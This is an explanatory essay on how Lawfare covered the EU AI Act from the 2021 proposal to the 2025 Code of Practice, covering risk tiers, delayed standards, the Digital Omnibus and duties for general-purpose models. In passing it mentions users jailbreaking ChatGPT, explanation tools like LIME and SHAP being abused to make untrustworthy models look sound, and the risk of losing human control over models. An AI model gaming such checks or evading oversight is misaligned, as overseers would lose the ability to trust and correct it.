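# Lawfare's coverage of the EU AI Act, from the 2021 proposal to the 2025 Code of Practice

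## Lawfare, the AI Act and the people who wrote about it

Lawfare is an American online publication on law and national security. Benjamin Wittes, its editor in chief, founded it as a blog in 2010 with the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its authors write for lawyers, officials, congressional staff and academics who know how a federal agency makes a rule but may never have had to follow a bill through the European Parliament. AI is one of many subjects it covers. In early October 2024, for example, Lawfare listed podcast episodes on Hezbollah, a legal threat to the January 6 convictions and the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill. A separate Lawfare podcast series, *Scaling Laws*, covers only AI policy. Its hosts intend it for legislators, the policy staff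 of AI companies and "tech-savvy law and policy students".

The EU's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law on artificial intelligence that applies in all 27 member states. Lawfare's contributors began explaining it to American readers a week after the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. They soon disagreed about whether its rules for risky systems had enough content to bind anyone, how it should treat general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and whether the EU or the United States would set the rules for American companies.

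### How the Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by use into four levels of risk, which the Commission drew as a pyramid. Gaumond (2021) explained the scheme for North American readers in *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The top level covers uses that the Act bans, including social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. High-risk uses, such as scoring loan applicants, come next. The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the EU market) may sell a high-risk system only once it meets a list of requirements. Limited-risk systems carry a duty of disclosure. A chatbot, for example, has to let people know that they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, is minimal risk and carries no new duties, though the Commission encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

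Two systems that use the same technique can fall into different risk levels. Gaumond pointed out that the Act would place no new obligations on a spam filter that runs on Bayesian statistics, a standard way of updating probabilities, but probably would on a Bayesian network that ranks emergency-room patients by urgency. The final text supports that guess by listing patient triage as a high-risk use. The levels also overlap. Gaumond called the limited-risk layer "porous" because a system that reads people's emotions can require disclosure to them and also count as high-risk.

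A system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as a machine, a toy or a medical device, or because it serves a purpose on the Act's own list. That list includes hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. The provider must manage the system's risks, govern the data that went into it, document the system, build in automatic logs, tell customers what it can and cannot do, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against these requirements that providers of systems on the list mostly carry out themselves. The provider then affixes the CE mark, the logo that toys and machines already carry in Europe.

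Rules based on how AI is used fit general-purpose models badly, since the same model can filter spam and sort job applications. The 2021 proposal had no rules specifically for these models. Parliament wrote some in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, and the final Act has a separate chapter for them with two layers of duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*,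 a commentary on the final negotiations, describes whether to regulate model developers at all as one of the most heavily lobbied questions.

The AI Act requires disclosure to chatbot users and covers the underlying model in a separate chapter. The high-risk duties apply only when someone puts the chatbot to a listed use, such as screening job candidates. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) describes the high-risk rules in a sentence that a newcomer could read as covering all chatbots.

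For American readers, the Act's reach matters as much as its content. It covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and it covers companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. MacCarthy and Propp (2021) noted in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, Lawfare's first article on the subject, that the output test could cover companies with no presence on the European market.

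### From proposal to enforcement

The main dates are these:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission published its proposal.
- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. Closed talks between Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, followed. Brussels calls them trilogues.
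- 8 December 2023: the negotiators reached political agreement.
- 13 March and 21 May 2024: Parliament and then the Council adopted the Act.
- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force.
- 2 February 2025: the bans began to apply.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers began, three weeks after the Commission had published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to meet them. Models already on the market have two more years, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains.
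- 2 August 2026: the Commission's AI Office, which supervises those providers, gained its enforcement powers, a step that Hackney, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Puts American Tech Companies on Notice*, reported for an American trade readership.

Forecasts of this calendar held up fairly well. Gaumond guessed in June 2021 that the EU institutions would need at least two to three years to agree on a text and that it would apply two years after that. Agreement took two years and eight months. In the summer of 2023, lawyers' forecasts were a little early. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) expected the final law around December 2023 or January 2024, and Benizri, Evers and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation*, thought it had a good chance of passing before the end of the year. The political deal came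 in December, but the formal votes continued into May. By February 2024, forecasts had become too cautious. Covington's *EU AI Act Key Takeaways from the Compromise Text* (2024) and Raul and Mushka (2024), in *The U.S. Plans to ‘Lead the Way’ on Global AI Policy*, expected Parliament's full vote in April, but it took place on 13 March.

The high-risk duties are missing from the list because their dates have moved. The Act as adopted set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for safety components of products, matching the 24 and 36 months after entry into force that Raul and Mushka reported. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for listed uses would start six months after the necessary technical standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Those for product components would start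 twelve months after the standards became available, and no later than 2 August 2028. MacCarthy and Propp describe this as a delay of 16 or 24 months, but the 24 is right only if counted from August 2026. Product components were due in August 2027, so their delay is 12 months. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, has since written that the omnibus "has given Europe more time", and welcomed its new ban on systems designed to generate intimate imagery without consent.

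Because the text kept changing, the Lawfare articles describe different versions of the Act. The two 2021 articles cover the Commission's proposal. *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist* (Pouget, 2023) draws on that proposal and the Council's version. A month after Parliament's vote, Benizri and colleagues also took its amendments into account. Only the articles from February 2024 onward are based on a text close to the current law, so the earlier ones are out of date in places. They give the maximum fine as 30 million euros or 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the final figures are 35 million and 7 percent. They call a business that uses an AI system a "user"; the final Act's term is "deployer". The ban on social scoring covered only public authorities in 2021 and now covers private companies too.

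The definition of AI changed as well. The proposal relied on an annex of techniques that included machine learning and logic-based systems and was broad enough to cover ordinary statistics. Some critics in 2021 mocked it as a plan to regulate Bayesian estimation. Gaumond correctly answered that falling under the definition does not by itself create any duty, but two years later Benizri and colleagues still objected that the wording covered virtually all algorithms. The lawmakers dropped the annex and followed the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy democracies. According to *EU AI Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the final text, the new wording also aligns with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

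### The authors and their positions

MacCarthy is a fellow at Brookings, Lawfare's partner, and teaches at Georgetown University. Propp was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU from 2011 to 2015 and is a fellow at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. He also advises companies on transatlantic digital policy, but one of his and MacCarthy's main complaints in their 2021 article was that the proposal left Big Tech "virtually unscathed". Gaumond was a graduate student at Laval University in Quebec, working on AI and access to judicial information, and wanted the United States to help shape the law while it could still be changed.

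Pouget had a technical background, with published papers on the verification of AI systems, and was a visiting research analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The article's doubts are accordingly about what engineers know how to test. Pouget later compiled a public guide to European standard-setting for AI, which others have since updated (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022, in *Standard Setting*). Emborg works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI.

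Practising lawyers contributed to four of the ten pieces in the table below. Benizri works in the Brussels office of WilmerHale, an American law firm, and wrote the July 2023 article with three colleagues there. One of them, Evers, advises clients that build foundation models (the 2023 term for general-purpose models); another, Togawa Mercer, is a former managing editor of Lawfare. The four lawyers end the article by warning that companies that wait for a clear legal framework before managing their AI risks may find they have wasted time. The advice is sensible, and law firms also earn fees from giving it. Eugenia Lostri, Lawfare's fellow in technology policy and law, interviewed Evers and Benizri in October 2023 for the podcast *Comparing Approaches to AI Regulation with Arianna Evers and Itsiq Benizri* (Lostri, Evers and colleagues, 2023). Benizri returned in February 2024 to discuss the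 final text in *Itsiq Benizri on the EU AI Act* (Lostri, Benizri and Patja, 2024). Lawfare reran the second conversation from its archive on 5 July 2025, five days before the Code of Practice came out.

Raul and Mushka work at Sidley Austin, a law firm whose clients include companies with a stake in AI rules. Raul was previously general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Their article is the most favorable of the ten to American AI policy, and some of its praise is for draft guidance from that office.

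Academics are the main speakers on most of the 2025 podcasts. *Contrasting and Conflicting Efforts to Regulate Big Tech* (Bradford, Klonick and Frazier, 2025) features Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the phrase "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad. Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University and a senior editor at Lawfare, had spent a year in Europe studying the EU's platform laws. Kevin Frazier, the host, directs a programme on AI innovation and law at the University of Texas and also holds positions at the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, which both favour light regulation.

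Frazier's guest in December 2025, Graham Dufault, had a more direct stake. He is general counsel of ACT | The App Association, a trade association for app developers. *Graham Dufault on Small Businesses and Navigating EU AI laws* (Frazier and Dufault, 2025) draws on the association's own survey of more than 1,000 small and medium-sized firms. Three days later, the association called the EU's AI law "ill defined and overly broad" in a statement about American state laws (ACT | The App Association, 2025). The survey may still be sound, but its sponsor was not neutral in the dispute.

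| Date | Authors or speakers | Form | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2021 | MacCarthy and Propp | Article | What does the proposal require, and what does it leave out? |
| 4 June 2021 | Gaumond | Article | How does the risk-based approach work? |
| 12 January 2023 | Pouget | Article | Can anyone write workable technical standards for AI? |
| 17 July 2023 | Benizri and colleagues | Article | How do the EU, British and American approaches differ? |
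| 23 October 2023 | Lostri and colleagues | Podcast | How do the American and EU approaches compare in practice? |
| 13 February 2024 | Raul and Mushka | Article | Will the United States or the EU lead on AI rules? |
| 16 February 2024 | Lostri and colleagues | Podcast | How did the final text come about, and what comes next? |
| 4 September 2025 | Bradford and colleagues | Podcast | How do the EU and the United States differ over Big Tech? |
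| 9 December 2025 | Frazier and Dufault | Podcast | How do small firms cope with the EU's AI rules? |
| 15 December 2025 | MacCarthy and Propp | Article | What would the Digital Omnibus change, and why now? |

None of these authors and speakers was an EU official or came from a consumer or civil rights group. Propp, the only one who had worked in government in Brussels, represented the United States there. Klonick, Frazier and Schaake (2026) later discussed American AI policy in *An EU-perspective on America’s Approach to AI with Marietje Schaake*, on 1 May 2026. Schaake was a member of the European Parliament until 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

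## Whether the rules for high-risk systems would bind anyone

The Act requires "suitable" risk management and an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems. These terms can bind a company only if someone can say what they require of a particular product. In April 2021, MacCarthy and Propp thought the Commission's proposal had a sound structure but left out important duties. That June, Gaumond defended the structure and objected mainly to the exceptions for facial recognition. In January 2023, Pouget argued that nobody knew how to turn the Act's terms into a test for neural networks, the technique behind most recent AI.

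### The gaps of 2021 and the final text

MacCarthy and Propp had reason to call the proposal "comprehensive and thoughtful". Providers would have to check a high-risk system before selling it and keep collecting data on its performance afterwards. American regulators already expected much the same of companies whose financial models they oversaw, so at least one industry knew how to do this. National authorities could demand documents and even source code, and order a company to withdraw a system.

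They complained about what companies could leave out or keep to themselves. The high-risk list did not cover the algorithms behind social media, search, online shopping or app stores, although public concern about AI centred on the companies that run them. People had a right to know that they were talking to a chatbot, but not that an algorithm had sorted them for a job, a loan or a public benefit. The recitals (the explanatory preamble) discussed algorithmic bias at length, but the binding articles did not clearly require providers to measure how a system treats different groups. The conformity assessment was "a procedure, not a document", and for most systems the provider checked its own work and produced no audit report for the public or a regulator to read.

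MacCarthy and Propp slightly overstated this last point when they wrote that a provider could withhold even its declaration of conformity, the signed statement that a system meets the rules. Article 60 of the proposal set up a public database of the listed high-risk systems and required it to include a copy of the declaration. But the declaration is only the provider's own claim, so the complaint about missing evidence still holds.

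The final Act answers some of these complaints:

| Complaint in 2021 | Final Act | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| People need not know that an algorithm sorted them | Article 26(11): deployers of listed systems must tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Notice alone does not reveal how much the system counted |
| Affected people get little information | Article 86: a right to an explanation of certain decisions | Covers only listed high-risk uses |
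| Bias assessment is barely required | Article 10(2): providers must examine their data for bias and act to detect, prevent and reduce it | No duty to publish the results |
| Providers check themselves | Article 43: still true of every listed use except biometrics | No public audit report |
| Big Tech's algorithms are off the list | Mostly still off it | Other EU law covers part of the gap |

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The European consumer organisation BEUC takes some credit for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) adds that explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. Companies may not explain enough for that. An employer could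 report that a score counted heavily against an applicant without being able to say why the score was low. An article published by AlgoSoc also casts doubt on the right's practical effect, because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

The final Act also adds a duty that the proposal lacked. Under Article 27, some deployers must assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13 2024*, identifies these deployers as public authorities and those that use a system to evaluate people's creditworthiness or price their insurance. Most private employers are therefore exempt, although hiring is a high-risk use.

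Big Tech's absence from the list was partly deliberate. MacCarthy and Propp themselves suggested that the Commission was dealing with the platforms through the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. In 2023 Parliament tried to add the recommender systems of the largest social networks to the list, but negotiators left them out. The Digital Services Act does make the largest platforms assess their risks and undergo audits. According to the final text of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), regulators should start from those assessments when they examine AI built into such a platform.

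The negotiators also opened a gap in the rules that did not exist in 2021. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, even if its use is on the high-risk list, when the system only does something minor such as a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document that judgment and register the system, and the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

Gaumond had fewer complaints about the high-risk rules. Gaumond argued that the duties depend on how a system is used, in reply to observers who saw a plan to regulate Bayesian statistics. In Gaumond's reading of the human oversight requirement, the overseer must know the system's main limitations, notice when it goes wrong and be able to override it or switch it off, but need not understand how it reached a particular decision.

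Gaumond's article directed its criticism at the rules on facial recognition. The proposal banned police from identifying people in public places in real time, except to search for victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to pursue suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence, from terrorism and rape to computer crime. A judge or independent authority had to approve each use, though in an emergency approval could come later. The ban did not cover private companies, which could use the same technology under the high-risk rules. MacCarthy and Propp noted that police could still search old footage, as the FBI did after the Capitol riot. San Francisco, Boston and Portland had already barred their own departments from using facial recognition, and Gaumond thought this weakened the EU's claim to lead on fundamental rights.

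Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban real-time biometric identification entirely, but Article 5 of the final Act keeps all three exceptions. The Act does halve the list of offences to 16, and Article 26 generally requires authorisation for searches of recorded footage. Gaumond's objection still applies to most of the uses the Act still allows.

### Pouget's argument about standards

Pouget raised a problem that better drafting could not have fixed, unlike most of the gaps above. EU product laws set out what a product has to achieve and leave the engineering to harmonised standards. Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act. National standards institutes send experts to the two bodies' committees and vote on the drafts. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those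 that do are presumed to have met the law. A company that uses another method typically has to prove that the method protects consumers at least as well.

These standards also have to be more exact than most guidance on AI. Pouget quotes an American framework that tells organisations to develop, plan and document their responses to risk, which almost any company could claim to do. A European standard must contain "objectively verifiable" requirements, and consultants from Ernst & Young check the drafts before they become official.

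Pouget next concluded, on engineering grounds, that nobody was likely to produce a set of tests for "robustness" or "accuracy" without significant holes. Tests catch the failures that their designers imagined, but a neural network can fail in other ways because nobody writes the rules it follows. It adjusts a very large number of internal settings until its outputs fit a set of examples, and it can fit them for the wrong reasons. Some image classifiers learned to recognise the background instead of the object. Others relied on pixel patterns that people cannot see, which researchers discovered only when someone thought to test for them. Users got ChatGPT to produce dangerous content within hours, although OpenAI had worked to prevent that.

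If a system cannot be made reliable, the Act's other safeguard is human oversight, but Pouget was no more hopeful about that. Researchers had shown in 2020 that developers could abuse LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools for explaining a model's decisions, to make an untrustworthy model look sound. Gaumond's modest reading of human oversight avoids part of this objection, since an overseer who only has to know the system's limitations does not need such tools. But finding those limitations again requires good tests.

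Pouget did not dismiss standards altogether. Record-keeping and monitoring would help to weed out bad systems, and imperfect tests might be enough for narrow, low-risk uses. For neural networks in high-risk uses, Pouget expected one of three outcomes:

- **Weak standards.** The standards bodies adopt the tests that exist, some of which developers can game, and dangerous systems pass. Pouget thought this might be the likeliest result if bodies with large industry interests were left to decide alone.
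- **Unhelpful or unfinished standards.** The consultants keep rejecting drafts, vague standards slip past them, or the law takes effect first. Outside assessors and national authorities then decide case by case, at great expense and without consistency.
- **Requirements that neural networks cannot meet.** The EU accepts this and keeps them out of many high-risk uses until engineers understand them better. Pouget said that this would not necessarily be a bad thing.

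### A hiring system under the Act

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants with a neural network trained on past hiring decisions. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and ranking people by their personal characteristics is profiling, so the company cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption. It must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including an appropriate level of accuracy.

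The provider first has to decide what accuracy means. If it means agreement with past recruiters, the network can score well by copying their prejudices. Suppose the provider instead has a reliable record of who could do the job, and that 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants were qualified. A network that made no mistakes would shortlist those 50 men and 30 women. To shortlist 40 of each, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. Shortlisting all the qualified applicants and no one else is a reasonable idea of fairness, and so is shortlisting men and women at equal rates, but the provider cannot do both here, and the Act does not specify which to choose.

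A standard could settle that choice, but it could not so easily address the failures Pouget had in mind. The provider can swap a woman's name for a man's on the same CV and check that the ranking stays the same. That test will not reveal whether the network ranks people lower for a gap year or for belonging to a particular sports club, because someone has to suspect those problems before testing for them.

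The provider then assesses its own compliance by reviewing its documentation and quality management. It signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system. If a harmonised standard named a measure and a threshold, a system that passed the test would be presumed to conform. Without such a standard, the provider chooses a measure, records its reasons and finds out whether the choice was "appropriate" only if an authority later asks. A careless provider may never hear from an authority, so this uncertainty mainly burdens conscientious ones.

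The people affected are better off than they would have been under the 2021 proposal. The employer must tell applicants about the system, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the provider's documentation through the national market surveillance authority. They could then discover that the provider ran a bias test badly or never ran one, though only after the system was in use.

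### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard came out that month, while the rest were still in development. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. A committee can write such a standard without knowing how to test a neural network, so its coming first fits Pouget's view of what was feasible.

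Other parts of the system were late too. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had not yet named an enforcement body. Pouget had assumed that national authorities would at least be in place to decide cases if the standards failed.

The EU responded by postponing the duties. Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. The Commission had proposed tying the start dates to the readiness of the standards, up to a latest date. The final law drops that link and uses the latest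 dates, which are 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for product components. Parliament and the Council attribute the delay to late standards and missing national authorities.

The postponement also covers most of the improvements on the 2021 proposal, including the duties to notify affected people and to carry out fundamental rights assessments. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is not postponed, but it depends on the delayed rules that define a high-risk system, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either.

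Many systems will avoid the rules for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the omnibus makes clear that selling one unit beforehand also exempts later units of the same model. The provider of the hiring software could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without a conformity assessment. AI products change often, which will limit the exemption's value, but companies still have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

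The omnibus also narrows the product side of the high-risk category. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, and most of the Act's direct rules no longer apply to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Pouget was willing to let demanding rules keep some systems off the market. Both think a delay helps only if the missing work gets done.

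### Which of Pouget's outcomes came about

The standards are still unfinished. The standards bodies have published one in three and a half years. The EU postponed the high-risk duties instead of letting them apply without the standards, so as of December 2026 they bind no one. If the standards are late again, the duties will start anyway in December 2027, and providers and authorities will face the case-by-case decisions that Pouget described.

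That record does not prove the task is technically impossible. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to speed up European standard-setting in general, so slowness is not unique to AI. The AI committees also have to settle questions that are not technical. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* carries a statement that they must make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. One such choice is between the two kinds of fairness in the hiring example, which no advance in testing would settle.

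Pouget reported that human rights organisations were nervous about leaving such choices to industry-led bodies. That worry has lasted, and on 25 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, closed an inquiry into the matter. The case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026) shows a finding of no maladministration. Two days later, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she nevertheless asked for more openness about the standards bodies' work.

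Weak standards remain possible. The 2021 proposal required data that were "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. The final Article 10 requires this only "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule achievable but a breach harder to prove. The main evidence will be the standards on accuracy, robustness and data. Pouget was too pessimistic if they name measures and thresholds. But if they mostly describe procedures for choosing a measure, a provider will be able to follow them without showing that its system works well. There is little sign of the third outcome, since neither the Act nor the omnibus excludes neural networks from high-risk uses.

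Pouget's premise looks weaker than it did in 2023, but only in part. Developers and outside evaluators now attack language models systematically before release and find many failures they would once have missed. Some useful tests have never required an understanding of the network. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Such an audit is objectively verifiable and close to what MacCarthy and Propp found missing from the proposal, but it would not detect the penalty for the sports club. Better tests find more failures but don't show that none are left, and the omnibus still lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent to AI.

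The argument also depends on how much certainty the law requires. Pouget wanted tests that would give real confidence in a system's safety and respect for rights, but lawmakers can settle for less. The omnibus bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, including general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026 without waiting for a harmonised standard. Regulators could similarly read "appropriate" accuracy in a hiring system as the best that competent providers currently achieve. The high-risk rules would then bind companies even if the standards were poor. But providers would have less warning of what the rules require, and the best available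 system might still not be good enough for the people it ranks.

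## Rules for general-purpose models, the AI Office and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models were added to the law after the high-risk rules but took effect sooner, even though a dispute over them in late 2023 put the whole law at risk.

### From the 2021 gap to Parliament's amendments

The Commission's 2021 proposal placed its duties on whoever sold a system for a listed use. If the provider of the hiring software had rented access to a large language model from OpenAI instead of training its own neural network, it would still have had to document the training data, show that the system was accurate and sign the declaration of conformity. OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and was the only company that could retrain it, but it would have had no binding duty to help the provider.

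The member states tried to close this gap first. The Council's December 2022 version extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the details to a later Commission decision. Parliament's June 2023 amendments went further and covered foundation models directly. Benizri and colleagues reported that developers of generative models such as the one behind ChatGPT would have had to tell users that AI had produced the content, design the model not to generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data in its training set.

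The article covered Parliament's plan for foundation models in one paragraph. It described only the extra duties for generative models, so an American reader could have mistaken the plan for a set of transparency rules. The duties for all foundation models were heavier. Every developer, whatever its size, would have had to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, bring in independent experts, and register the model in an EU database.

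### The dispute of November and December 2023

By late October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a two-tier plan. All developers of foundation models would have transparency duties, and those with the most capable models would also have to test them for serious risks and let outsiders check the results. This addressed the complaint that Parliament's text put the same burden on a start-up as on OpenAI. Then, in early November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any size, and Parliament's negotiators broke off a meeting over it.

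The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper later that month. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do, where it fails and how it performed in tests. They would also follow a code of conduct, which the paper called "mandatory self-regulation". Companies that broke the code would face no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if companies kept breaking it.

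There was a serious argument for this. The Act had always regulated uses, and the high-risk rules would apply to the hiring software whichever model it ran on. Pouget's doubts about testing neural networks apply even more to a model with no fixed purpose, so lawmakers risked requiring tests that nobody knew how to carry out. Europe also had two promising developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both lobbied against the rules, and neither could absorb legal costs as easily as Google.

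Supporters of the tiers could reply that a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it, and that most of the companies building those products cannot find or repair it. A model can also be dangerous outside the Act's list of uses, for example by helping someone plan a cyberattack. And the tiers already protected small developers, because the heavier duties would apply only to models that cost tens of millions of euros to train. This seems the better argument about who should carry the duties, though the three governments had the better argument about how much detail a law could usefully contain.

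The deal of 8 December 2023 reflects both. It kept two tiers of binding duties, enforced by fines, but stated the duties in general terms and left the detail to a voluntary code of practice. It exempted developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence from some of the paperwork, unless the model carries systemic risk. France resisted for several more weeks before the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024.

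Lawfare's readers learned little of this at the time. The description of the podcast by Lostri and colleagues, published two weeks after the ambassadors' vote, mentions that "some nations maintained some reservations" and that the conversation covered how domestic politics shaped the final text. It does not name the countries or the rules they objected to. Raul and Mushka wrote that generative AI had disrupted the negotiations and that European industry leaders had urged officials not to hold back the continent's own developers, but they did not mention the three governments that took the same position.

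Raul and Mushka saw the disruption as a reason to prefer the American approach, in which each agency adapts its own rules. That argument looks weaker now that the chapter lawmakers added late is in force and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules it had been drafting since 2021. One reason for the difference is that the late chapter applies to a few dozen companies under a single regulator and did not have to wait for harmonised standards.

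### The duties and the compute threshold

Article 53 sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must give the AI Office technical documentation on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own duties, so the provider of the hiring software no longer has to guess about the model. Their copyright policy must respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining under EU copyright law. Their public summary must describe all the training content, whereas Parliament had wanted it to cover only copyrighted material.

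Article 55 covers only models with systemic risk. It requires providers to try to make a model misbehave as part of evaluating it, and to secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. Parliament had wanted a risk assessment for every foundation model. The three governments gained most on this point, because the final Act requires an assessment only for models with systemic risk.

To estimate whether a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations, people commonly multiply its number of parameters (adjustable internal settings) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion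 tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it tracks a model's cost better than its danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that would have counted as exceptional in 2023. The Commission can change the threshold. Raul and Mushka pointed out that President Biden's 2023 executive order had set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

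### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Covington's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the first two are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third is for providers of models with systemic risk. That chapter's chairs were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

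| Duty in the Act | Who has it | What signatories of the Code agree to do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | All providers | Fill in a standard form and keep it for ten years |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Obey machine-readable opt-outs when collecting web pages, leave out known piracy sites, and take complaints from rightsholders |
| Public summary of training content | All providers | Nothing extra, since the Commission issued a separate template |
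| Evaluation and risk reduction | Providers of models with systemic risk | Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model against that limit, and send the AI Office a report by the time of release |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Protect the model's parameters against outside thieves and insiders |

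Signatories must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each risk, the provider describes levels of risk, preferably in terms of what the model can do, and says which levels it will accept. It then tests the model and puts safeguards in place. If the risk is still above the accepted level, the provider must not release the model.

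The Code is much more specific than Article 55, but the provider still sets its own limit. A lenient company can choose one that its model already meets. The main check is that the AI Office sees the reasoning and can object, which is why Prović (2025) wrote in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha signed the Code of Practice. France and Germany had resisted binding rules in the interest of Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, but by signing, both companies accepted the detailed version of those rules. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer.

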